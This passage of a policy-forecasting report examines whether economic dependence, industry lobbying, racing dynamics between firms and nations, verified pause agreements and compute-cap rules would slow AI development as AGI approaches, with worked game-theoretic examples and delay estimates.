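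The result rests on three assumptions. The first is that policymakers learn mostly from AI in use. If tests can reveal a danger before release, as tests of hacking ability sometimes do, *N*₁ is smaller. The second is that economic growth brings political power, though not in direct proportion. An interest group needs to deliver votes, and Callander lists four things that help: the number of voters who work in the industry or supply it, a message the public likes, money, and supporters in the right electoral districts. The third is that the industry is fairly united. Callander suggests that policymakers could keep control by splitting the industry into competing political camps, or by giving an independent agency authority over AI early on.

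### How much the economy depends on AI

Estimates of AI's share of American growth vary widely. Gizmodo quotes one economist who attributed 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 to investment in information equipment and software. It also quotes Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs, who put the contribution of AI investment in 2025 at "basically zero". Much of the difference comes from imports. If a company spends $100 on foreign chips, investment rises by $100, but imports rise by the same amount and GDP does not change.

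*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates that AI contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualised GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, or about 35%, but only 0.14 points in the quarter before, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The estimate adds up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computer equipment. It therefore includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers.

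Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (2026) similarly attributes about a third of growth in 2026 to AI. For the second quarter, the share was 50% on the broadest definition without subtracting imports, and 36% on the narrowest with imports subtracted. The investment firm Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* gives a much higher estimate. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that AI-related investment and imports were about equal in the third quarter of 2026, so they roughly cancelled out.

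The figures after subtracting imports better measure what a brake would directly cost the American economy, because cancelling a data centre also cancels imports. The figures before subtracting imports show how much business the sellers and builders would lose, and therefore how hard they might lobby. *The macro implications of the AI investment boom* (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts expect five large technology companies to invest $892 billion in 2026, nearly twice what they expected a year earlier, and $1.13 trillion in 2027. The buildout averages 1.9% of GDP over 2022 to 2029, compared with 2.3% for the American railways of 1865 to 1890.

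Rising share prices add to the economy's dependence on AI because people spend more when they feel richer. Knightley estimates that gains since ChatGPT's release have raised consumer spending by about $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP. This is probably too high, since it attributes the whole rise in households' financial assets to AI.

Some businesses would benefit from a brake on AI. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that AI is taking resources from the rest of the economy. Companies in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. These companies could ally with anyone who wants to limit data centres, though they may not see AI as the cause of their problems.

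Most users do not yet depend heavily on AI. Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, report that 55% of Americans and 37% of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. But Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2–3% of households pay for it, typically $20–30 a month. More firms are adopting AI, but most use it only in shallow ways, according to surveys cited by Soto and colleagues. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* finds no financial benefit yet for companies outside tech. Firms that use AI lightly and have not profited from it could give it up fairly easily, although they may hope to gain more from better models.

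Governments' dependence is the hardest to measure. The American government sees AI as vital to national security, and the Trump administration has exempted many AI components from its broad tariffs, even though AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025. The exemption is a sign of political influence. But the same administration ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, so needing AI has not stopped officials from acting against particular models.

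### Size and political power

Large economic figures are often poor evidence of political power. The table compares some of these figures with the ingredients Callander lists. Nvidia's revenue comes from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026), the number of users from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Anthropic's valuation from Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

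| Figure | What it measures | What it adds to political power |
|---|---|---|
| About a third of US growth | Cost of a sudden slowdown | A strong argument if a recession looks likely |
| Nvidia's quarterly revenue, $115.8 billion | Spending on chips | Money, but few votes |
| Anthropic's valuation when it went public, $1.3 trillion | Investors' expectations | Money, and shareholders who would oppose a fall |
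| OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users | Popularity | Few votes, unless users expect to lose the service |
| 319,000 construction jobs above trend | Employment | Votes where companies are building |
| $79 million spent by AI campaign groups | Campaign spending | Money aimed directly at elections |

The user figure is the most misleading. The United States has about 340 million people, so at least 70% of OpenAI's users must live elsewhere and cannot vote in US elections. Many of the users who do live in the United States could use an AI daily and still want the government to regulate it.

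Share ownership is similarly uneven. The richest 20% of American households by income hold 72% of the country's wealth, and the bottom 60% hold 15%. A fall in AI share prices would anger many campaign donors but directly cost most voters little.

### The industry's money in the midterms

The 2026 midterms were the first large test of whether AI companies could turn money into political power. Most of the money was spent by super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and a national law that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had substantial backing from Anthropic.

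Leading the Future gained little from its spending. Its largest expenditure in a competitive general election race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also spent over $8.1 million to oppose Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a New York primary. Bores lost despite about $15 million from Public First, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for aggressive federal regulation.

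The network was in trouble before election day. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. The network even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin think its main mistake was opposing regulation that voters overwhelmingly wanted.

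However, these results are weak evidence that industry money does not work. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, says only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Most of the Republicans either network backed in close races lost, so the Democratic wave probably mattered more than the candidates' views on AI.

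Callander gives the cryptocurrency industry as an alarming example of a new industry buying influence. It became the largest political donor of the 2024 elections. In 2026 its main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. White argues that much of the industry's influence came from politicians' fear of its money, and that this fear should now be much weaker. Hashim expects the same for AI.

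An industry can therefore lose political power as it grows, which Callander's account of steady erosion does not allow for. The AI industry had more money in 2026 than in 2024, but it was divided and lacked a popular message. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that politicians had come to see AI's leaders as a serious liability.

The theory may predict outcomes better once Congress starts work on a law. Callander draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that organised groups usually defeat a larger public whose votes do not depend on the issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which under 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Lobbyists can still weaken a bill's details after the public stops paying attention, and Leading the Future has over $20 million left.

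### Companies that ask for limits

The leading AI companies have supported brakes, although they should have been the strongest opponents if dependence made companies oppose them. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. The trigger was Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that safety work needed time to catch up with AI's abilities. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day at the end of November.

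David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports. The term means that an industry gets the government to regulate in its favour, usually by making it harder for new companies to compete. Karpf (2026) shares this suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares to the public when it asked everyone to slow down.

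Callander's chapter supports part of this charge. It predicts that the first companies in a market will lobby for standards that suit their own technology and keep later entrants out. A company that asks for regulation may therefore be protecting its business, so such requests alone do not disprove the theory of dependence.

The charge fits some rules better than others. Compulsory audits and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue, so they could protect the leaders. Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait, however, applies mainly to companies at the frontier. It would stop Anthropic from using its best model to pull further ahead, but would also make overtaking harder for a close rival.

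In September, Sacks had also objected that companies can slow down without the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). They can, but a company that does so alone may lose its lead to a rival at home or in China. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will nonetheless delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, in addition to its 14-day waiting period. This is some evidence of sincerity, though the waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require.

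For an AGI forecast, whether a rule constrains the leading company matters more than companies' motives for supporting it. A law that Anthropic wanted for selfish reasons would still delay AGI if it slowed Anthropic, while a rule that held back only smaller companies would hardly change when AGI arrives.

### Existing models and further progress

Dependence on existing AI models should make it harder for governments to withdraw them, but no harder to limit the training of stronger ones. A hospital that uses a model to write medical notes would suffer if the government shut the model down, but it could carry on as before if the government only stopped companies from training a stronger one. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took existing models away from customers, so growing use should make that type of measure harder to repeat.

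Such a limit might even help current users. Leicht expects customers and researchers to compete for the same scarce chips, so a company that trained less could serve more customers or charge them less. Users would still lose the improvements they had hoped for. The distinction is also weaker for security agencies, which may need newer models to defend against attackers who have them.

Investors depend much more on further progress. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, over 14 times the figure a year earlier. Its $1.3 trillion valuation was about 40 times that revenue annualized, which makes sense only if investors expect rapid growth to continue. If they valued a company that had stopped improving at ten times annual revenue, a permanent freeze would cut Anthropic's value by three quarters, to about $330 billion.

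A temporary brake would do less damage. If investors discount future profits by 10% a year, delaying all of a company's profits by one year lowers its value by 9%, and a five-year delay lowers it by 38%. The loss could be smaller, because the company would also postpone some of its spending and its rivals would have to slow down.

The evidence from share prices is mixed so far. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced a six-week training delay. But a delay that short should reduce the company's value by only about 1%, too little to detect in such a volatile share. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that technology shares fell sharply after the midterms because investors feared that limits on construction would slow the data centre buildout.

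A large fall in AI shares would affect people who own none. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that a fall of about 7% in American shares between June and December 2026 would stop household wealth from growing that year, which would lower GDP growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point. A brake on training could therefore weaken the economy even if every AI service kept running, and politicians would have to defend it to voters who had lost income but noticed no change in the AI they use.

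## Races between rivals and other game-theoretic models

A politician who accepted the economic cost of a brake might still reject it because a rival would not stop. Race pressure is the incentive not to slow down because another company or country may gain the lead. The trigger functions above leave it out or treat it as a number that weakens the brake. Game-theoretic models treat slowing down as a choice, and each player's best choice depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing course alone, though every player may dislike it.

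### Two teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later work still cites. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

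A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, and suppose both choose safety *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *ε* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which costs *ε*/2. Neither team wants to change when the gain equals the cost, so

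*s* = *µ*/(2*e*), or 1 if this is larger than 1

With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team cuts safety to stay in the race. At full enmity, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one only has to move fast enough to discourage the weaker one, and its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. The table gives the chance of disaster with *µ* = 1.

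| Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. If teams know about their rival as well as themselves, the danger is unchanged at full enmity but lower at half enmity, because a team that sees it has a clear lead can be careful and still win. The race is still safest when teams know nothing. Adding teams usually increases the danger, and with five teams that know nothing and have full enmity, the chance of disaster in the model is 80%.

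Armstrong and colleagues thought teams in 2013 were close to ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. As AGI gets nearer, teams learn how hard it is and so leave the model's safest condition. The model therefore suggests that developers will take more risks near AGI unless they also become friendlier to each other. It also supports Charnock and colleagues' worry that publishing too much about internal models could intensify the race.

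The result depends on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If safety work also made AI more useful, teams would have less reason to skimp on it. The teams also choose only once, so neither can slow down in response to the other.

### Racing at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

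For example, suppose the winner gains 1 if AGI causes no catastrophe, every firm loses 10 if it does, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. The firm that builds AGI then has an expected payoff of 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. A firm that drops out while its rival continues loses 2 on average, but one that races and wins half the time loses only 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.

The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so raising it from 10 to 100 would not change the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a race in which a catastrophe would hit all the players. Even a warning shot that doubled the estimated risk to 40% would only reduce the advantage of racing from 0.4 to 0.3.

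However, this assumes that dropping out does not make AGI safer. If one firm's exit cut the risk from 20% to 15%, that firm would lose 1.5 by leaving and 1.6 by staying, so it would leave. A firm whose decision affects the whole race has more reason to stop than one of many followers.

Limiting compute, for example by restricting data centres, might delay AGI but also make it riskier if there are few firms. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

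The model also provides another explanation, besides sincerity and regulatory capture, for why companies ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Such a firm would welcome a rule that slowed it down only if the rule applied to everybody.

### Firms that choose when to stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

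Their model has two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While at least one firm is advancing the frontier, both face a hazard of a disaster that would end their profits. Once both have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. A firm therefore continues as long as the percentage gain in profits from its own progress exceeds the hazard.

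In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.8 per period if its rival stands still, but only 0.3 if the two advance together. The hazard of disaster starts at 0.2 per period and grows by about half each period. Firms that could decide jointly would stop after one period, when the hazard reached 0.3, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. Rivals that see each other's decisions immediately stop later, after between 1.9 and 3.5 periods, which raises the chance of disaster to between 44% and 78%.

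Competition makes the firms stop late, but they do choose to stop in response to danger, without a government forcing them. A firm is willing to stop at the upper limit because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, there can be a second equilibrium in which both race until disaster. In another example, this equilibrium appears when detection takes more than 15 periods on average. The threshold is so long because the hazard in the example is very high. Racing firms would survive for only about one period on average, so almost any chance of a joint stop is worth taking.

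Trust matters as well. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be irrational and never stop. With an average detection time of two periods, the same example gives three cases:

- If each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
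- Above 17%, racing forever becomes less likely. At 50%, two rational firms would do so at most 4% of the time.

Faster detection does not always help. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8%, cutting the average detection time from 2.5 periods to one removes the equilibrium in which both stop immediately, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only if detection takes less than about 0.6 periods.

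The most important assumption is that the danger ends when training stops. If existing models stayed dangerous afterward, firms would compare their gains with the growth of the risk instead of its level. Firms that already faced a high risk would have less future profit to protect, so they would race for longer. Fudenberg and Koh call this having "nothing left to lose". It would weaken firms' incentive to stop just when AI was most dangerous.

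### A society that gets richer

Other models replace the rivals with a planner who chooses for a whole society. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), technology raises consumption but may cause an existential catastrophe. The planner can give up some consumption to reduce the risk, and gives up more as society gets richer.

The reason is that an extra unit of consumption matters less to someone who already has a lot. Suppose consumption *c* gives utility 1 − 1/*c*, so an extra unit adds about 1/*c*². Giving up 1% of consumption then costs about 0.01 × *c* × 1/*c*², or 0.01/*c*. If this lowers the yearly hazard by Δ, the benefit is Δ × *V*, where *V* is the value of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. The sacrifice is worthwhile if

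Δ × *V* > 0.01/*c*

If consumption rises from 2 to 20, the utility lost by giving up 1% of it falls to a tenth. Total utility rises from 0.5 to 0.95, so the future is worth 1.9 times as much. The richer society will therefore give up 1% of its consumption for a measure that prevents only one nineteenth as much risk. As a result, the hazard can rise while a society is poor and fall once it is rich, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

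This effect is probably too slow to matter if AGI is close. If consumption grows by 2% a year, it rises by 6% in the three years of the fast world, which makes society only about 6% more willing to pay for safety. It rises by 27% in the twelve years of the slow world. The effect would be much larger if AI made people rich before it became dangerous.

A willingness to pay for safety also does not imply a willingness to slow down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that stagnation is not safe if dangerous technology already exists, and that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate. Faster development brings forward both technical solutions and the wealth that pays for safety. In an earlier version, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) also argue that faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology.

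In an even earlier version that Aschenbrenner wrote alone, policy may still be unable to prevent catastrophe if the risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to safety research diminish rapidly. For example, if doubling the economy quadruples the hazard but doubling safety spending only halves it, the hazard doubles each time the economy and safety spending both double.

Rivalry can also keep countries from doing what the planner would choose. In a 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. This is the model's main weakness as a forecast for AI, because the countries with the most wealth to protect are also the ones in the race.

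### Waiting for evidence

A planner may also slow the adoption of a technology to learn whether it is harmful. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that society should adopt a technology gradually while it is learning about the risks, and that companies adopt too quickly when they do not bear all the harm.

Suppose an AI system would bring benefits of 1 a year for ten years, but has a 30% chance of causing irreversible harm of 30. Adopting it now has an expected value of 10 − 9 = 1. If society waits two years for tests that settle whether the system is safe, and adopts it only if it is, the expected value is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. But a company that had to pay for only a third of the harm would value immediate adoption at 10 − 3 = 7, so it would not wait.

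If a more powerful system doubled both the benefits and the harm, the gain from waiting would double too. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that faster growth can justify slower adoption when the damage is large and increases with the technology's productivity. This gives a planner a reason to slow AI more near AGI, though it supports slowing the use of AI more than its development.

Waiting helps policymakers only if it produces evidence. If they learn mostly from AI in use, as in Callander's account, they can still reverse course after a delay, but they will have learned little from it.

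Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator who does not know how evidence about a technology's dangers will arrive. According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which calibrates limits on monthly risk, Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit that adapts to what people learn gives the best worst-case guarantee. For example, suppose one rule yields 10 if the evidence comes early and −20 if it comes late, while another yields 5 if it comes early and 2 if it comes late. The second rule has the better worst case, even though the first does better if the evidence comes early.

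Such a limit tightens after bad news and loosens after good news, so it depends on evidence of danger, not on capability itself. A regulator who expected early evidence and cared about the average outcome might prefer a different rule. Fudenberg and Koh point out that an earlier version of the work covered several AI firms but not competition between them. A limit that works inside one country may be hard to maintain if a rival abroad ignores it.

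### Verifying a mutual pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI when one is six months behind the other. If the leader paused alone, the follower would need 12 months to close the six-month gap. This is because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as it catches up.

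Under an agreement, each country can either pause or secretly continue. The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of strategic control and the costs of development.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5. Monitoring can change this, because a country that detects cheating in time can restart its own programme and leave the cheater with 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *q* is the chance of detection in time, a country will comply when

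*q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires *q* to be at least 32%. If the rate of detection is *m* per month and a country has *w* months in which it can still respond, *q* equals 1 − e^(−*m* × *w*), so *m* × *w* has to be at least 0.383. The less time the countries have to respond, the more monitoring they need. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27 × *m*. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, its gain from pausing together instead of racing. That limits *m* to 0.056, so the countries need at least 6.9 months to respond.

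The time the follower would need to catch up in secret shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply. They keep adding chips, and total compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the agreement is not worth what it takes to deter a secret advance. The gap in AI capabilities between the countries stays the same, so anyone who looked only at capabilities would see no change.

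| Change to the example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

These dates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the payoffs or the cost of monitoring. The direction of the effect is more reliable. Growth in compute causes it, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips would stop it. Without such a freeze, the five-year pause in *AI 2040* would need far cheaper monitoring than the example assumes.

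Deterrence in this model is also limited. A 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but 68% of attempts would still succeed. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for. Even with enough monitoring, racing remains an equilibrium if each country expects the other to race.

Greater danger can undermine the agreement. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the agreement cannot start until month 6.1 and lasts only until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. The rival knows this, so the threat to resume racing does not deter it. Safety research during the first six months makes a race survivable enough for the threat to be believable.

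In the AI Futures Project's plan for a verified pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. When the American government assessed a treaty with the Soviet Union, it treated collecting information, judging how serious a violation was and responding in time as separate tasks. Inspectors could collect good information under an AI agreement and countries could still fail to respond in time. Inspections can also expose secrets that a country needs for its defence. Political scientists Coe and Vaynman use this risk to explain why arms control is rare, but Gan leaves it out.

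### Which models predict a brake near AGI

| Model | Who chooses | Brake as AGI approaches | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Rival teams | Weaker | Teams learn how capable they are |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Rival firms | Weaker if more firms join | Dropping out does not protect a firm |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Stronger | Firms see and trust each other, and stopping ends the danger |
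| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | A planner | Stronger, but slowly | Wealth arrives before the danger |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | A planner | Stronger while harm is uncertain | Waiting produces evidence |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | A regulator | Depends on the evidence | The regulator can enforce a limit |
| Gan | Two governments | Weaker as compute grows | Monitoring does not get cheaper |

Only some of these models describe progress toward AGI directly. For the others, the table shows what each model implies if AGI brings more information, more firms or more compute.

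The racing models differ mainly in whether one player's decision to stop makes the others stop. If it does, rising danger eventually outweighs the gain from being ahead. Otherwise, a player that stops gives up the prize but still faces most of the risk, so even a very large danger may not slow the race.

Fudenberg and Koh also model precisely how the pressure to stop competes with the pressure to continue. In their example, the hazard grows while the gain from getting ahead stays at 0.8, so the hazard eventually catches up. If the gain grew as fast as the hazard, which could happen if the leading AI made each further improvement more valuable, the firms would never want to stop.

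### What a planner should do and what governments will do

A planner's best policy is a recommendation, so a forecaster who treats it as a prediction will overestimate the restraints on AI development. In the two-team race, a planner in charge of both teams would choose complete safety, because cutting safety equally in both would not change who wins. The chance of disaster would be zero, compared with 50–67% at full enmity. In the example with two firms, even a joint decision based only on the firms' own profits would cut the risk from at least 44% to 22%.

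The racing models represent governments better. A RAND model in which nations choose whether to accelerate AGI suggests that their incentives will favour acceleration until they can coordinate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a country may be reluctant to adopt safety measures that slow its AI development if it thinks others are not doing the same. An intelligence report about its rivals could therefore make a country more or less willing to adopt such measures, even without any change in AI.

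*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for racing has severe problems even if a government cares only about its own country. But governments can misjudge their interests, so this is a better argument for advising a government not to race than for predicting that it won't.

These models also omit the response lag. Their players act as soon as their incentives change, apart from delays in detection and restarting. A year before AGI in the fast world, two governments could both come to prefer a pause and still fail to negotiate, ratify and verify one in time.

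The recent behaviour of AI companies fits Fudenberg and Koh's model fairly well. The companies' leaders endorsed slower development at nearly the same time in September. Anthropic's training delay since then is a much smaller step than stopping permanently, and the company loses little if rivals do not follow.

Governments have more often tried to protect a lead. The Trump administration's June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 targeted foreign users and did not limit training. Measures like this can still make it easier to slow down later by limiting what rivals can copy. In Gan's example, halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower increases the time the follower needs to catch up from 12 months to 14.9, so the leader could pause for almost three months longer without being overtaken.

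## Rules written in advance to slow AI at set thresholds

The brakes described so far depend on how people react after an event, but legislators can also set the response in advance. A law might require every AI company to cut the compute it uses for research once AI can replace the company's programmers. A forecaster then doesn't have to guess the trigger function, because the law specifies what starts the slowdown and how strong it is.

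A forecaster has to estimate the chances that legislators adopt a rule before AI reaches the threshold, that officials notice AI has reached it and enforce the rule, and that later governments keep the rule. If these chances are 50%, 80% and 70%, each assuming that the earlier steps succeed, the rule slows AI in 28% of cases.

Such a rule shortens the response lag. In the fast world, a political reaction that began halfway to AGI and took two years came half a year after AGI. If legislators had already passed a rule with the same threshold, and officials could enforce it within three months, it would take effect 15 months before AGI.

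### Company leaders ask for pacing

Pacing means controlling when companies develop AI above a given capability level. The employees' letter in July asked for the tools to do this. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, having industry and democratic governments jointly control the pace, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, but Karpf asked whether the industry should be policing itself.

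More specific proposals followed in November. On the 22nd, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits. On the 30th, Amodei published principles for a law, and Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing AI would mean in practice, so opponents attack things its supporters do not want. Leicht still expects governments to try it soon, because progress is fast and incidents keep happening, and expects them to use a flawed mechanism if nobody has worked out a good one by then. A forecaster who accepts this should expect the timing of government action to depend on AI progress, and the size of the slowdown to depend on which proposals are ready.

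### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project published four options for the United States in August:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on customers.
2. Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes. That leaves 5% for making AI more capable.
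3. A lag on the models that companies use for AI research, which is the nine-month rule described earlier.
4. A cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below, say, 1% a month.

The group regards the pause as a stopgap. Companies could still prepare training data for later and make existing models cheaper to run. The second option requires publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would have to share the results with its competitors. The group would start by setting the share of compute for safety at about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

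The group is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI fully automates coding, but its members disagree about whether to start now. It also proposes letting the government relax the risk cap if China speeds up. The group estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. An American rule could therefore gain about a year, while an international agreement, such as the one in *AI 2040*, could gain much more.

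A fixed share of compute takes the same fraction from a company however fast AI is advancing, while a nine-month lag sets the company back more when progress is fast. If the boost that AI gives to research doubles every five months, a nine-month-old model provides 29% of the current boost. If it doubles every ten months, the old model provides 54%. The group suggests that people who doubt AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the lag, since they should expect it to change little.

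### How much delay the rules would cause

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a follow-up from 18 November, simplifies the second option to a single cap on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year's delay is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more lasting policy.

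A rough calculation gives a similar figure. In the example of a company without a cap, 64% of compute goes to this kind of research. A 15% cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, its research compute returns to the old level in a little under 13 months. It then grows as fast as before, so the cap delays progress once, and the delay grows only if the government lowers the cap.

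Lifland estimated the effects of Amodei's proposal and of the steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before research use | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait before research use | TED-AI | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait before research use | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
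| 60–90 day wait before research use | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on capability research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

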